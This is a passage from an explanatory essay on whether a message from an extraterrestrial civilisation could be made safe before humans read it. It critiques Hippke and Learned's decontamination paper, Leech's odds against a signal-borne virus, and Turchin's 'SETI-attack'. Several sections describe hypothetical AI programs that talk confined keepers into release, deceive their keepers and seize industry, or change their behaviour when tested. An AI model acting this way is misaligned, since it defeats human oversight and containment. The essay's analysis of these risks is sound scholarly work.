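# Can a complex message from an extraterrestrial civilisation be decontaminated with certainty before a human reads it?

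## What is a complex message, and why might it be impossible to make one safe?

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the part of astronomy that looks for evidence of technology beyond Earth. Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed in 1959 that civilisations could communicate between the stars by radio, and Frank Drake ran the first search soon afterwards (Supercluster, *What Has SETI’s Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?*). Radio is still the main method. Astronomers point a dish at a star and look for signals in a very narrow band of frequencies, which transmitters routinely produce but nature rarely does. The *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), a voluntary code of conduct that the International Academy of Astronautics publishes for the field, also lists laser emission, excess heat from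 energy use on a vast scale, and artefacts as possible evidence.

Nobody has confirmed a detection of any signal from an extraterrestrial civilisation. In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, Margot (2026) reported on a search for radio emission from more than 70,000 stars and planetary systems. He concluded, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light years hosts a transmitter that the search could have detected. The software flagged some 100 million candidate signals, all of which came from human equipment such as phones, satellites and aircraft, according to Universe Today's *We've Been Listening for Ten Years. Here's What We Heard*. Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million programme that began in 2015, had one candidate that passed all the filters its team then used, a narrowband signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri. According to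 *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026), the team later found similar signals in data from other parts of the sky and attributed the candidate to human interference.

The message is hypothetical, but researchers have considered whether one could be made safe before anyone read it. Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory near Chicago, called in the 2000s for researchers to decontaminate SETI signals. Hippke and Learned (2018) replied in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that nobody can do this with certainty for a complex message.

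### From a signal to something readable

A beacon is a signal that shows that a transmitter exists but carries no other recoverable content. *Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) contrasts it with an information-rich signal, from which receivers could recover structure, images, data or machine-readable material. At first, astronomers might not know which of the two they had, because a steady tone could accompany a fainter, broader signal that only a more sensitive telescope would reveal. For example, the "Wow!" signal of 1977 was a 72-second burst that nobody has detected again. If it was artificial at all, the telescope in Ohio may have caught only its raw energy and missed any modulation that held a message (Cooper, 2026, *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*).

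Garrett lists five stages between the antenna and a reader: receipt, detection, extraction of information, decoding and interpretation. At receipt, the telescope turns radio waves into a stream of numbers. Detection means finding something in those numbers that noise and interference cannot explain. Extraction yields a sequence of symbols, in the simplest case ones and zeros. Decoding turns the symbols into text, a picture or something else that a person can look at. The procedure that does this is called the decoder. The receivers may write it themselves or take it from the message, and this difference matters a good deal later on. Interpretation is working out what the text or picture means.

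Success at one stage is little guarantee of success at the next. In an exercise called A Sign in Space, a project team transmitted a simulated alien message and released it for anyone to decode. Thousands of volunteers extracted the signal within days but needed another year to recover the image inside it, a diagram of amino acids.

A complex message is one whose size or structure makes a computer necessary to decode, display or understand it. Size alone would be enough, since a gigabyte of plain text, at 3,000 characters to the page, fills more than 300,000 pages. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) gives some of Carrigan's size estimates: about one gigabyte for a desktop operating system, one to ten gigabytes for an education through graduate school, and 25 exabytes (25 billion gigabytes) for all the world's information plus a profile of every inhabitant. Carrigan's main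 point was that senders can transmit large amounts of information cheaply, and that a message could easily be too big for its purpose to be apparent.

### Data, code and the machines that run it

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between data and code. Data is information that a machine stores, copies or displays, such as a column of daily temperatures in a spreadsheet. Code is a set of instructions for a machine to carry out, such as a formula that averages the column. An interpreter is a program or machine that carries out instructions it receives as data, as the spreadsheet program does when it reads the characters of the formula and calculates the average. The formula does nothing when it is printed on paper. Similarly, bits from space have no effect on a computer until something on Earth, by design or by accident, treats them as instructions.

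Interpreters vary widely in what they can do. A washing machine follows the setting on its dial, but no setting will make it play chess. A Turing-complete system, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Even some systems built for other purposes are Turing-complete, including TeX, the typesetting system in which many mathematicians and physicists write their papers. TeX's commands are meant to place symbols on a page, but a programmer can use them to compute anything, so a file that looks like a document may be a program.

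An embedded program is a set of instructions inside a message that does something only when a receiver runs it. An embedded artificial intelligence would be one kind, and most of the literature is about that kind.

### Four ways to come to harm

People have at least four different worries about a message from space, and a precaution against one may be useless against another.

The message could contain code that, like an ordinary virus, attacks the receiving computer by exploiting flaws in the software that records or displays it. This could happen without anyone deciding to run the code, but the sender would have to know a good deal about computers on Earth.

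The sender would not need to know anything about terrestrial computers if the message described a computer from first principles and supplied a program for the receivers to run on it. A reader commenting beneath the Centauri Dreams article distinguished this case from a virus, arguing that if a signal did work as a virus on one of our computers, that would be strong evidence that it had not come from space. An interstellar Trojan horse is a more coherent idea, because the receivers would build the computer and run the program themselves.

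A message could also contain instructions for making something. In the television series *Pluribus*, which Cooper takes as his starting point, astronomers receive a recipe for an RNA-based virus, scientists make it, and it escapes from the laboratory. None of this involves a compromised computer. Hippke and Learned give a more tempting example, in which a cure for cancer arrives as blueprints for nanobots that nobody understands.

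Finally, the meaning of a message could do harm by itself. Hippke and Learned imagine a short statement that the senders will make the Sun explode tomorrow. It could cause panic whether or not it was true. A longer text might demoralise a culture more slowly. As a precedent, they mention the idea, which historians still debate, that the Bible destroyed the Roman Empire. Printing the message on paper and switching off the computer does not protect against a harmful text or a harmful blueprint.

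None of this requires a hostile sender. Garrett considers the terrestrial risks more immediate: people may misread harmless information, act on a wrong decoding, or execute instructions they do not understand, a case he calls more speculative. He also notes that a machine-learning system trained only on human language and imagery may appear to succeed by producing a fluent, coherent reading that reflects its training rather than the signal.

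### Three meanings of "decontaminate"

The word "decontamination" comes from biology. In the abstract of *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), Carrigan began from the remote but recognised possibility of biological contamination from space and suggested that signals might also carry something harmful. The biological case shows how much the word covers. A laboratory studying a rock brought back from Mars could sterilise it to remove anything harmful, test it to try to establish that it was harmless, or leave it unaltered and study it inside a sealed cabinet so that anything dangerous stays there.

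All three have counterparts for a message. Removing the harm would mean changing the message, for example by keeping the pictures and deleting every part that a machine could execute. Proving that there is no harm would mean inspecting the bits and showing that displaying or running them cannot cause any. Safe handling would mean quarantine, with the message stored or run on equipment cut off from other systems.

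A laboratory can succeed at one of these jobs without succeeding at the others. It can sterilise a rock without learning what lived on it, and a perfect cabinet would make the test unnecessary. Anyone who claims that decontamination is impossible must therefore rule out all three or say which one they mean. The claim also depends heavily on the words "with certainty", because a method that fails once in a billion cases does not meet that standard, though most people would still call it a good method.

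### From a television serial to a preprint

The worry is nearly as old as SETI. In October 1961, a year after Drake's first search, the BBC began to broadcast *A for Andromeda*, a serial by the cosmologist Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot. Its scientists pick up a signal from the direction of the Andromeda galaxy, and one of them, John Fleming, realises that it is a computer program. It comes with plans for a more advanced computer, another program for that computer to run, and data for it to process. The British government builds the machine at a military site. The machine produces instructions for making living cells and eventually a human being, Andromeda, who helps with missile defence and a healing enzyme. By the time Fleming has persuaded his colleagues of the danger, the military does not want to give her up. Fleming destroys the machine with an axe, and Andromeda burns the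 copies of the message. The serial already contains most of the later argument, namely that the receivers run the program by choice, that its gifts make it hard to switch off, and that destruction is the only sure remedy.

Carrigan also came to the subject through fiction. He and Nancy Carrigan wrote a novel, *The Siren Stars*, which the magazine *Analog* serialised in 1970. Three decades later he raised the question seriously with his colleagues. Some of them argued that a signal could not contaminate a terrestrial computer because the peculiar logic and code of our machines form an "impenetrable firewall". In his 2002 conference paper, *The Ultimate Hacker*, he suggested ways to test that argument and to decontaminate signals. In a second paper, published in *Acta Astronautica* in 2006, he recalled Odysseus and the Sirens and proposed, half-jokingly, to "strap the chief astronomer to the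 receiving tower" before she listened. His practical suggestions included analysing signals on isolated, quarantined machines.

Michael Hippke, of Sonneberg Observatory in Germany, and John Learned, a physicist at the University of Hawaii, considered those suggestions and judged them insufficient. They submitted their three-page paper to a preprint server on 6 February 2018 with the remark "comments welcome".

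### The argument, step by step

Hippke and Learned do not number their steps, but the argument has five.

1. People can study a simple message on paper. The example is a puzzle that the astronomer René Heller set in 2017, a string of 1,902,341 bits. That number is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757, which hints that the bits form a grid of black and white dots. Once somebody has seen this, a printout will do, and any remaining harm must come from what the message means. Hippke and Learned argue this step from actual cases, and it is the most secure of the five.

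2. Complex messages need computers. Here they argue from practicality. They concede that anyone could "in principle" examine any message on paper, but large technical diagrams, equations and algorithms would make this unreasonable, and nobody can work through billions of decompression instructions by hand.

3. To use a computer on such a message can amount to running the sender's code. They give two reasons: even a typesetting language such as TeX is Turing-complete, and a sender who compressed the message would have to supply a decompression algorithm, which is code. These examples show that a message *may* contain a program. That every complex message forces its receivers to run one is a stronger claim, and Hippke and Learned give no argument for it.

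4. Isolation fails in the end. They support this with a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence in a sealed computer on the Moon, and with two publications on the confinement of AI. In their story the prisoner trades cures for small favours, works on a guard whose daughter is dying, or wins over the public. The ways out are plausible enough. The conclusion that the AI "will be eventually released" is an assertion.

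5. The receivers can therefore only destroy the message or accept the risk. This follows if the earlier steps have closed off every other course.

Hippke and Learned write that they "show" decontamination to be impossible, but their paper contains no formal proof. It has no definition of harm and no theorem, and its one displayed equation, a formula from number theory, only illustrates how much easier mathematics is to read when typeset. Computer scientists have proved that some questions about programs are undecidable, which means that no single procedure can answer them correctly in every case. A proof that no test can clear every message would naturally start from such results, but Hippke and Learned do not use them. They simply state that the technical risks of anything beyond plain text and printable images are "impossible to assess beforehand".

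The argument also becomes narrower at the fourth step. The second and third steps concern any message that requires a computer, which would include a large compressed archive of photographs. The fourth concerns only one kind of message, an artificial intelligence that introduces itself, learns its keepers' language and bargains with them. An archive of photographs can't bargain, so showing that no prison could hold the AI would not show that nobody can safely unpack the archive. The paper has no separate argument about such archives.

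The meaning of "decontaminate" shifts in a similar way. The title and abstract read as a claim about all three senses of the word, but the detailed argument covers only containment. Hippke and Learned dismiss inspection in half a sentence, and they never consider removing a message's executable parts or writing a decoder on Earth to replace the sender's.

The fourth step also assumes that if the chance of escape in any single period is above zero, the AI will eventually be free. That follows only under further conditions. If the chance of escape is *p* every year, independent of what happened before, the probability that the AI is still inside after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. With a chance of one per cent a year, it is about 37 per cent after a century and below one per cent after five centuries. But if the keepers learn from experience, so that the chance starts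 at one per cent and halves every year, the probability that the AI *ever* escapes stays below two per cent, however long they wait. Eventual escape is certain only if the yearly risk does not fall too fast and the experiment never stops. In the scenario, the keepers can stop it whenever they like with remote-controlled fusion bombs.

However, the claim in Hippke and Learned's title does not require the program to escape eventually. If there is any chance that it escapes on the first evening, quarantine does not make it safe *with certainty*. The objection about probability does not refute this more modest conclusion, provided that the chance really is above zero, which their appeal to human error makes hard to deny. The conclusion is also much less alarming, since most precautions people rely on are not certain to work either.

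### What Hippke and Learned recommended

Many reports of the paper began with the idea of destroying the message. The Independent told readers it would be safest to discard messages from aliens without reading them. Universe Today ran the headline *If We Receive a Message From Aliens, Should We Delete it*, and Shostak (2018) discussed the paper under an equally excited title, *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*. Cosmos opened by advising readers to junk the message and wipe any hard drive it had touched.

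Hippke and Learned actually "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message. In the last sentence of their paper, they say they believe that the risk is very small, though not zero, and the potential benefit very large. They write that a complex message would have to be destroyed "in the risk averse case", where one accepts no risk at all. None of the headlines hinted at their recommendation. Cosmos did report it, in its final paragraph, and called it a remarkable volte-face.

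The charge is a little unfair, because one can consistently hold that nobody can guarantee a message's safety and that people should read it anyway. Patients reason the same way when they agree to an operation. But Hippke and Learned give no estimate, and hardly any argument, for their belief that the risk is very small. They cannot base it on quarantine, because they have just argued that a captive AI will go free. It has to rest almost entirely on the hope that few civilisations are malicious or careless, and they seemed to differ on that question when Universe Today wrote to them. Hippke thought it "overwhelmingly likely" that a message would be positive, while Learned saw no compelling reason to assume benevolence and asked whether any society had ever had a good experience after meeting a technologically advanced invader.

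They draw one practical rule from this, which is that humanity should not transmit code. It could instead send a plain-text encyclopaedia, pictures and music in a simple format that recipients could read without an advanced computer. Twelve years earlier, the commenter at Centauri Dreams had applied similar reasoning to alien senders, arguing that a civilisation that means well would probably understand the receivers' dilemma, and so its messages should be relatively simple.

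## Could a signal infect a computer that only records it?

Hippke and Learned imagine people who run an alien program and talk to it. Carrigan worried that a signal might behave like a computer virus and damage machines whose owners only meant to collect data.

From 1999, the SETI@home project at the University of California, Berkeley, sent recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to volunteers, whose home computers searched them for signals. Millions of computers took part, according to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005). According to a newspaper report circulated by the mailing list Information Security News, the project broke up the signals and sent them over the internet, and a screensaver worked on them while the volunteers were away from their desks. If one of those recordings had contained a virus, the project would have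 sent it to volunteers' computers as part of its normal work.

Carrigan thought SETI scientists were too relaxed about this, and he distrusted the assumption that aliens would be kind. A reader comment on the Centauri Dreams article quotes him as writing that survival of the fittest was the one ethical framework he had some confidence in. He wanted protective measures in place before any real signal arrived. According to SC Media's *ET could hack internet*, he looked for ways to "denature" signals, a term biochemists use for unfolding a protein so that it stops working. The SETI League says he saw the 1969 decontamination procedures for the first Moon rocks as a precedent.

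The comparison with rocks is weaker than it looks, because a microbe from another world might need little from its host except warmth and food, whereas a computer virus depends on the exact machinery of its host. Biological viruses are similarly dependent, and Cooper points out that a virus that infects you will not usually infect your dog. His colleagues made the same point with their "impenetrable firewall", but Carrigan remained unconvinced, according to Cosmos' *Don't open ET communications, researchers say*.

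The security specialists who commented sided with the colleagues, some of them without much argument. In *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat* (Schneier on Security, 2005), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called it the most bizarre threat of its kind to date, though he admitted it could make a cool movie. A bizarre threat may still be real, and at least one specialist worked out the odds.

### How data can turn into instructions

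Recording a signal doesn't require running it. Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student with Berkeley's SETI group, said in Gizmodo's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* that the group's searches look for signals and never execute or decode their content. He also admitted that the software does not check incoming data as rigorously as a security-conscious programmer would check data from the internet. Carrigan had worried most about the volunteers' computers, but these ran SETI@home, which Siemion said was an exception because security professionals had vetted it thoroughly.

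Missing checks cause a common flaw that can make a computer run data it was only meant to store. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data. If more data arrives than will fit, and the program does not check, the surplus overwrites whatever is stored next to that space. This may include the record of where in the program the machine should continue. Usually the program then crashes. But if the new record happens to point to the incoming data, the machine will carry out that data as instructions, although nobody chose to run it.

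An attacker who cannot see the machine must get three things right at once. The surplus must match the layout of that program's memory, or it will miss the record. It must contain the correct address, the number that identifies where the data sits. The data must also be a working program in the processor's instruction set, the code in which particular numbers stand for operations such as adding or copying. Bytes that stand for an addition on one processor may be meaningless on another.

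Attackers on Earth learn these things by studying a copy of the software or, if they can't get one, by probing the machine repeatedly and watching how it responds. A sender light years away cannot do either.

### Leech's estimate

In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), Marcus Leech, a former security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, gave the sender every advantage he could. He assumed that the sender knows Earth's computers use binary numbers, eight-bit bytes and addresses of about 32 bits. He also assumed that both sides have dishes the size of Arecibo's, and that the astronomers follow a beam only 0.007 degrees wide, keep all 100,000 bits that arrive each second and use software with a flaw the sender could exploit.

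These are generous assumptions. Engineers experimented with machines that counted in threes or tens, and Leech traces the eight-bit byte largely to the number of letters in the English alphabet. With a different history, people might have settled on seven, nine or eleven bits.

Even so, he supposes that radio-astronomy software could have any of 10⁸ memory layouts, with about 10⁹ addresses to choose from. He measured neither number and offers both for the sake of argument. Together they give the sender one chance in 10¹⁷ per try. The shortest try he considers is 256 bytes long and takes about a fortieth of a second to send, at his rounded rate of 10,000 bytes a second. Trying every combination would take about 80 million years, and on average the sender would succeed in half that time. With his longest tries, of 4,096 bytes, trying them all would take about 1.3 billion years. Most desktop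 computers have since moved to 64-bit addresses, which generally makes the right one harder to guess.

Even if the machine starts running the sender's data, that data must still be a working program. Leech allows 400 bytes for doing damage and another 400 for spreading to other computers, and he assumes the sender chooses all 800 at random. A byte can take 256 values, so there are 256⁴⁰⁰ different sequences of 400 bytes, which is about 10⁹⁶³, not 10⁹⁸⁰ as he writes. For 800 bytes the number is about 10¹⁹²⁷, not his 10²⁰⁰⁰. He guesses that 10⁹ of these sequences would work.

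| What the sender must guess | Odds according to Leech | Odds with the arithmetic corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Memory layout | 1 in 10⁸ | 1 in 10⁸ |
| Address | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 10⁹ |
| An 800-byte program that works | 1 in 10¹⁹⁹¹ | 1 in 10¹⁹¹⁸ |
| All of them in one try | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁹³⁵ |

The correction improves the sender's odds by a factor of 10⁷³ and makes no practical difference.

His guess that 10⁹ sequences would work is much further off than his arithmetic. Leech himself mentions the Slammer worm, a 376-byte program that spread from computer to computer in 2003. If 376 bytes are enough, the other 424 can contain anything, so at least 10¹⁰²¹ sequences would work. This raises the overall odds by about a thousand orders of magnitude, to roughly one in 10⁹²², but the attack is still hopeless.

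The same conclusion follows without such enormous numbers. A sender that had been transmitting since the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, would have worked through Leech's layouts and addresses about 170 times. It could therefore have made only about 170 guesses at the program, too few to try all 256 values of a single byte.

Leech's figure, however, is the chance that a sender who guesses blindly will succeed. The chance that a signal from space will infect a computer also depends on whether the sender really is guessing. It may be very unlikely that a sender has information Leech did not allow for, but it is surely likelier than one in 10¹⁹³⁵, so the figure alone cannot settle the question. Leech saw an irony in his result. Security experts, himself included, have a low opinion of "security through obscurity", the practice of relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works, yet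 he had found one of the very few threats that it adequately counters.

### What a distant sender could know

The speed of light limits how recent a sender's knowledge of Earth can be. If a civilisation 50 light years away replied at once to a broadcast from Earth, its information would be 100 years old when the reply arrived, because the broadcast and the reply would each take 50 years. A reply that arrived in 2026 would be based on the Earth of 1926, before anyone had built an electronic computer.

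The antivirus company F-Secure did the same exercise for a sender 25 light years away. In F-Secure's scenario, aliens see 1955 television in 1980 and decide to kill the makers of *I Love Lucy*. They then have to predict which processors and version of Windows people will be using in 2005, when their signal arrives.

Carrigan had his own reason to think that somebody might already have answered. In a paper for the International Astronautical Congress, he noted that Earth's early radio transmissions had reached about 400 stars, according to KDnuggets' *Keeping Watch for Interstellar Computer Viruses* (2003), which summarised an article by Leonard David for Space.com. But a reply could have reached Earth only from a star within half the distance those transmissions had travelled. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so only about 50 of the 400 stars would qualify. Anyone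 replying from near the edge of that smaller sphere would have heard only the earliest broadcasts, from before the computer age.

The delay protects us less against close neighbours. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is a little over four light years away, so a reply from there could draw on information less than nine years old, and many computers run for longer than that. But our broadcasts would also have to contain the relevant facts, and a television drama that shows somebody typing at a computer doesn't show how a radio astronomer's software arranges its memory.

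Leech assumes that the senders are not vastly cleverer than people, because he thinks vastly cleverer beings would find other ways to amuse themselves. That reason is rather weak, but he hardly needs the assumption, because much of what the sender would have to know came about by accident. To spread beyond the first machine, for example, a virus must use the network that connects it to others. Most computers now use a set of rules called TCP/IP, but engineers had many alternatives, such as X.25 and DECnet, that Leech considers equally viable. Nobody could deduce from physics which of them would become standard. A clever sender might do better than chance by guessing that people chose simple designs, but it still wouldn't know the details.

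Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, takes the danger more seriously but concedes most of this. He told Gizmodo that viruses might have evolved by themselves in the networks of an advanced civilisation, perhaps one that no longer exists, and might now copy themselves across the galaxy by taking over other civilisations' transmitters. He would cut SETI equipment off from all other networks. But he said that a virus works better the more it specialises, and that one able to infiltrate Earth's networks would have to be general "to a fantastic degree".

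### What a telescope records

Leech's most generous assumption in the sender's favour is that the astronomers convert the signal into the sender's own bits and store those. In a search that only records, the receiver instead measures the voltage from the antenna at fixed intervals and stores the measurements, noise included. The bytes in memory therefore differ from the bytes that the sender transmitted, and to produce an exact sequence in memory, the sender would have to control each measurement despite the noise.

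It would also be hard to overflow the computer's memory by sending too much data, because the receiver's own clock determines how many measurements it makes in a second, whatever arrives from the sky. An overflow would have to happen later, in software whose output depends on what it finds in the data. Siemion thinks a sequence of signals could in principle cause one, but says the sender would need very deep knowledge of both the software and the computers.

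Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, offered another reason not to worry in comments to Space.com, which SC Media repeated. He said that all radio searches average the signal and so lose "any high-information content message", and compared this to a microbe filter. Astronomers average because a faint, steady tone is undetectable in a thousandth of a second of data, but over a minute the random noise evens out and the tone remains. Anything that changes quickly also evens out. If a sender transmits 100,000 bits a second and the search stores one average for each second, each stored number replaces 100,000 bits, which would destroy any virus in the signal.

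The filter has two gaps. When a computer does the averaging, it has to handle the full data first. More importantly, nobody would go on averaging after a discovery, because astronomers would want the content and would record it in as much detail as they could. Under the draft revised Declaration of Principles that Cooper quotes, they should store all data that bear on the evidence, as far as practicable. Shostak's point therefore applies during the search, but not once there is a message to record.

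The draft also calls for best practice in the "safe, reliable and resilient handling of data". Garrett, who leads the revision, told Cooper that the draft does not explicitly address the risk of a harmful signal, although careful archiving would reduce that risk somewhat.

### A probe in the Solar System

Obscurity would not protect Earth's computers from a sender close enough to study them. In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested that a civilisation might make contact through a probe. Nobody has found one, but Hippke and Learned list places where other researchers have since speculated that one might be, including the Kuiper belt (the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune) and orbits around the Earth and the Moon.

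A probe near the Moon would pick up Earth's transmissions after little more than a second. It could listen for decades and keep up with each new generation of computers. If a signal had no effect, the probe could change it and try again. It would have the knowledge of the target and the feedback that Leech's distant sender lacks, so his odds would not apply to it. No calculation shows the probe's task to be hopeless, though it might still be difficult, because much of what the probe would need to know travels through cables or in encrypted form.

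That does not mean SETI recordings need special treatment. Siemion told Gizmodo that a sender who knew this much about terrestrial technology would do far better to attack the thousands of satellite ground stations, or the billions of mobile phones that constantly check for a signal from a mast. Quarantining SETI data would protect none of these. Checking the data for ordinary flaws is still sensible, because the only transmissions known to have reached SETI receivers came from people, and some people know exactly what software the observatories use.

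## How could a message carry a program that its receivers can run?

An interstellar Trojan horse is a message that describes a computer and supplies a program for it, so its sender avoids the guesswork that defeats Leech's sender. The receivers could build the computer, but they would more probably simulate it in software on computers they already have. The peculiarities of terrestrial computers would not protect them, because people who know those computers would do the translating.

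Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested something like this at a US–Soviet conference in Armenia in 1971. His example was an algorithm that generates the Fibonacci series (McConnell, *Algorithmic Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, 2004). Minsky also thought it would be better to send a computer than a picture, because a picture might look distorted on a planet with a different refractive index, whereas a computer depends only on which parts connect to which (Engadget, *Hitting the Books*, 2019).

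Hippke and Learned don't address the difficult part, which is how the receivers would understand the message. Their imaginary message opens with a friendly note in English and invites its readers to run the code by following the instructions. A real sender would have to start from something the receivers already know, such as counting.

### A toy message in four lessons

The sender teaches counting by pairing groups of pulses with numerals, with a sign between the two: one pulse is paired with 1, two with 10, three with 11 and four with 100. After a dozen pairs, the receivers can see that the numerals are binary and that the sign means "equals".

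The sender next introduces a new sign, such as ★, in four statements: 0 ★ 0 = 1, 0 ★ 1 = 1, 1 ★ 0 = 1 and 1 ★ 1 = 0. The digits 0 and 1 form four ordered pairs, and each pair has two possible results, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible operations. The four statements rule out all but one, which engineers call NAND. Its result is 0 only when both digits are 1. A designer can build every other logical operation from NANDs alone.

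**A small machine.** The sender shows a row of seven cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, then three numbers, then the changed row. For example, 0100000 followed by the numbers 1, 2 and 3 becomes 0110000. From enough examples, the receivers can work out that the machine applies ★ to the cells given by the first two numbers and puts the result in the cell given by the third.

A list of such instructions is a program, and five instructions are enough to add two binary digits. The table shows the machine's steps as it adds 1 and 1, which the receivers have put into the first two cells.

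| Instruction | What the machine does | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 | 1 ★ 1 = 0, into cell 3 | 1100000 |
| 1 3 4 | 1 ★ 0 = 1, into cell 4 | 1101000 |
| 2 3 5 | 1 ★ 0 = 1, into cell 5 | 1101100 |
| 3 3 6 | 0 ★ 0 = 1, into cell 6 | 1101110 |
| 4 5 7 | 1 ★ 1 = 0, into cell 7 | 1101110 |

The last two cells now contain 10, which is two in binary. The receivers can also use the program to check their work, since misreading an instruction would usually make some of the sums wrong.

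A student could write an interpreter for this machine in an afternoon, in any programming language.

### Why almost any computer will do

The toy machine runs through its list once and stops, so it can't do much. To become Turing-complete, it needs an instruction that jumps to another line of the list depending on what a cell contains, and a way to move along an endless row of cells. Further instructions would make it faster and easier to program, but would not let it compute anything new.

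Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can imitate any other machine of its kind, given a description of that machine as data. To imitate a toy machine that changes a row of cells, a computer keeps a copy of the row, looks up the next instruction, makes the change and repeats. Any general-purpose computer can do this. So although differences between processors would defeat a virus from space, here they affect only how the receivers write their interpreter, the program that does the imitating.

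A computer that imitates another can get the same results from a program, but not necessarily at the same speed. According to Centauri Dreams, Carrigan wondered what people would make of data that only a quantum computer could decipher. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one in principle, but some tasks would take longer than anyone could wait.

### Why a friendly sender might include code

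Brian McConnell, a communications engineer, has proposed messages of this kind for more than twenty years. In his 2004 design, the sender defines an imaginary computer with a few commands for arithmetic, comparison, memory and jumps. The sender can teach these commands through examples or by describing a network of NAND circuits. McConnell recommends both, so that the receivers can work out the commands in two ways. The receivers then compile a table in which, say, 12 means "add" and 13 means "subtract", and write software that carries out the commands.

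He returned to the subject in *The Alien Communication Handbook* (2021). MultiLingual's review of the book gives part of the reasoning, which is that a civilisation able to communicate over such distances has probably also developed sophisticated algorithms. McConnell's essay *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021) adds a more practical motive. Receivers will probably start listening in the middle of a transmission, lose the source whenever the Earth turns away from it, and wait years for an answer if they ask for a repeat. A sensible sender would therefore compress its data and add an error-correcting code, extra data that lets the receivers find and repair damage.

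Compressed and coded data look random, and nobody could guess the method from the numbers. McConnell proposes sending the unpacking procedure as a program. Heavy compression can shrink the "Blue Marble" photograph of the Earth from 27 megabytes to 0.4, a ratio of 66 to one, with some loss of detail. He would be surprised if no part of a transmission were algorithmic.

Hippke and Learned mention compression only in passing, and McConnell's reasoning supports their third step better. Even a sender who wants to send only photographs has an engineering reason to include code, though some senders might prefer to transmit slowly and without compression.

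Senders could also use programs to explain things. McConnell estimates that a simulation of the 1,000 most significant objects in a solar system, with their starting positions and velocities, would take less than 100 kilobytes, and the receivers could run it forward as far as they liked. A more elaborate program could answer questions immediately, whereas receivers would wait more than eight years for a reply from even the nearest star. McConnell calls such programs "proxies" for their senders and thinks that some might count as intelligent. Garrett compares the idea to a large language model from another civilisation, which would be both valuable and unpredictable.

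Guillermo Lemarchand's *Counting on Beauty* (2008) surveys thirty-four proposals for the form a message could take, including a "heuristic-algorithm" message made up of software that might interact with its recipients. Lemarchand suggests that its designers could make it withhold advanced knowledge from societies at a low level of ethical development. He means this as a kindness, but such a program would assess its users and change its behaviour according to the result, so people testing it would see only the behaviour it had selected for them.

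### A message that somebody has written

Paul Fitzpatrick, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began writing CosmicOS, a complete message of this kind, in 2005 or 2006. The lessons in its *Coding for contact* start with mathematics and logic, followed by conditional statements and lists, and then a Turing machine, some chemical elements and simulated logic gates. The message is 303,242 symbols long, uses four different symbols, and compresses to about 25 kilobytes.

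It also contains a small interpreter for the Java virtual machine and a tiny game that runs on it, according to the project's description. The Java virtual machine is an imaginary computer that programmers on Earth have written software for since the 1990s. An alien who got the interpreter working could therefore run simple software of a kind that people use on Earth. Senders elsewhere could likewise use a simple machine to introduce us to a better one.

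In CosmicOS's *Sending the lambda calculus into deep space*, Fitzpatrick says that the listener can either study how a piece of code works or just learn from examples what it does. He admits that this assumes a listener with a computer, or one patient enough to work through the code without one. Human receivers would meet that condition. CosmicOS shows that a message carrying a program can be short, but it doesn't show that a stranger would understand it.

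### Turchin's SETI-attack

A hostile sender can use the same ingredients. Alexey Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* (2018) describes what he calls a SETI-attack, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The sender builds a beacon that astronomers thousands or even many millions of light years away will recognise as artificial.
2. A weaker transmitter near the beacon repeats a message full of information, preferably at least once a year.
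3. The message begins with pictures, sent line by line as in early television.
4. The pictures show transistors, resistors and other radio parts next to symbols for them, and a blueprint in those symbols describes a simple computer. Turchin's choice has six commands and a tape for data.
5. A program for the computer follows, together with bait, such as an offer of medical help, power over rivals or access to a galactic internet.
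6. Somebody runs the program, an AI, and gives it information about the outside world.
7. The AI deceives its keepers, gains control of industry and turns the matter of the Solar System into transmitters that repeat the message.

The program is the only essential part of the message. The senders use the rest to tell the receivers what the program is and persuade them to run it. Turchin expects hostile signals to outnumber harmless ones because a successful attack creates new transmitters.

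His listed conditions are more demanding than they appear. Other civilisations must exist, far enough apart that signals reach new victims well before spacecraft could. Strong AI must be possible as an ordinary computer program, and the starting program must be small enough to transmit. He tries to relax the condition about AI by saying that the program needs neither consciousness nor creativity. But the condition remains demanding, because he still requires superhuman expertise in astrophysics, electronics, computer science and game theory.

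Turchin is overconfident in having "no doubt" that people would recognise the pictures. He reasons that eyes have evolved many times on Earth and that both sides would want the message understood, but in A Sign in Space, thousands of volunteers took a year to recover one image from a human sender. Fitzpatrick, who worked on machine vision, avoids pictures in CosmicOS because he doubts that other minds would make sense of them as people do. However, the attack could work without pictures, since McConnell's lessons rely on arithmetic.

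Turchin replies to such criticism that a single hole makes a system vulnerable, so proving it safe requires closing every hole. That is a fair point about proof, but it doesn't make the particular hole he describes any more likely to exist.

### How much could a sender transmit?

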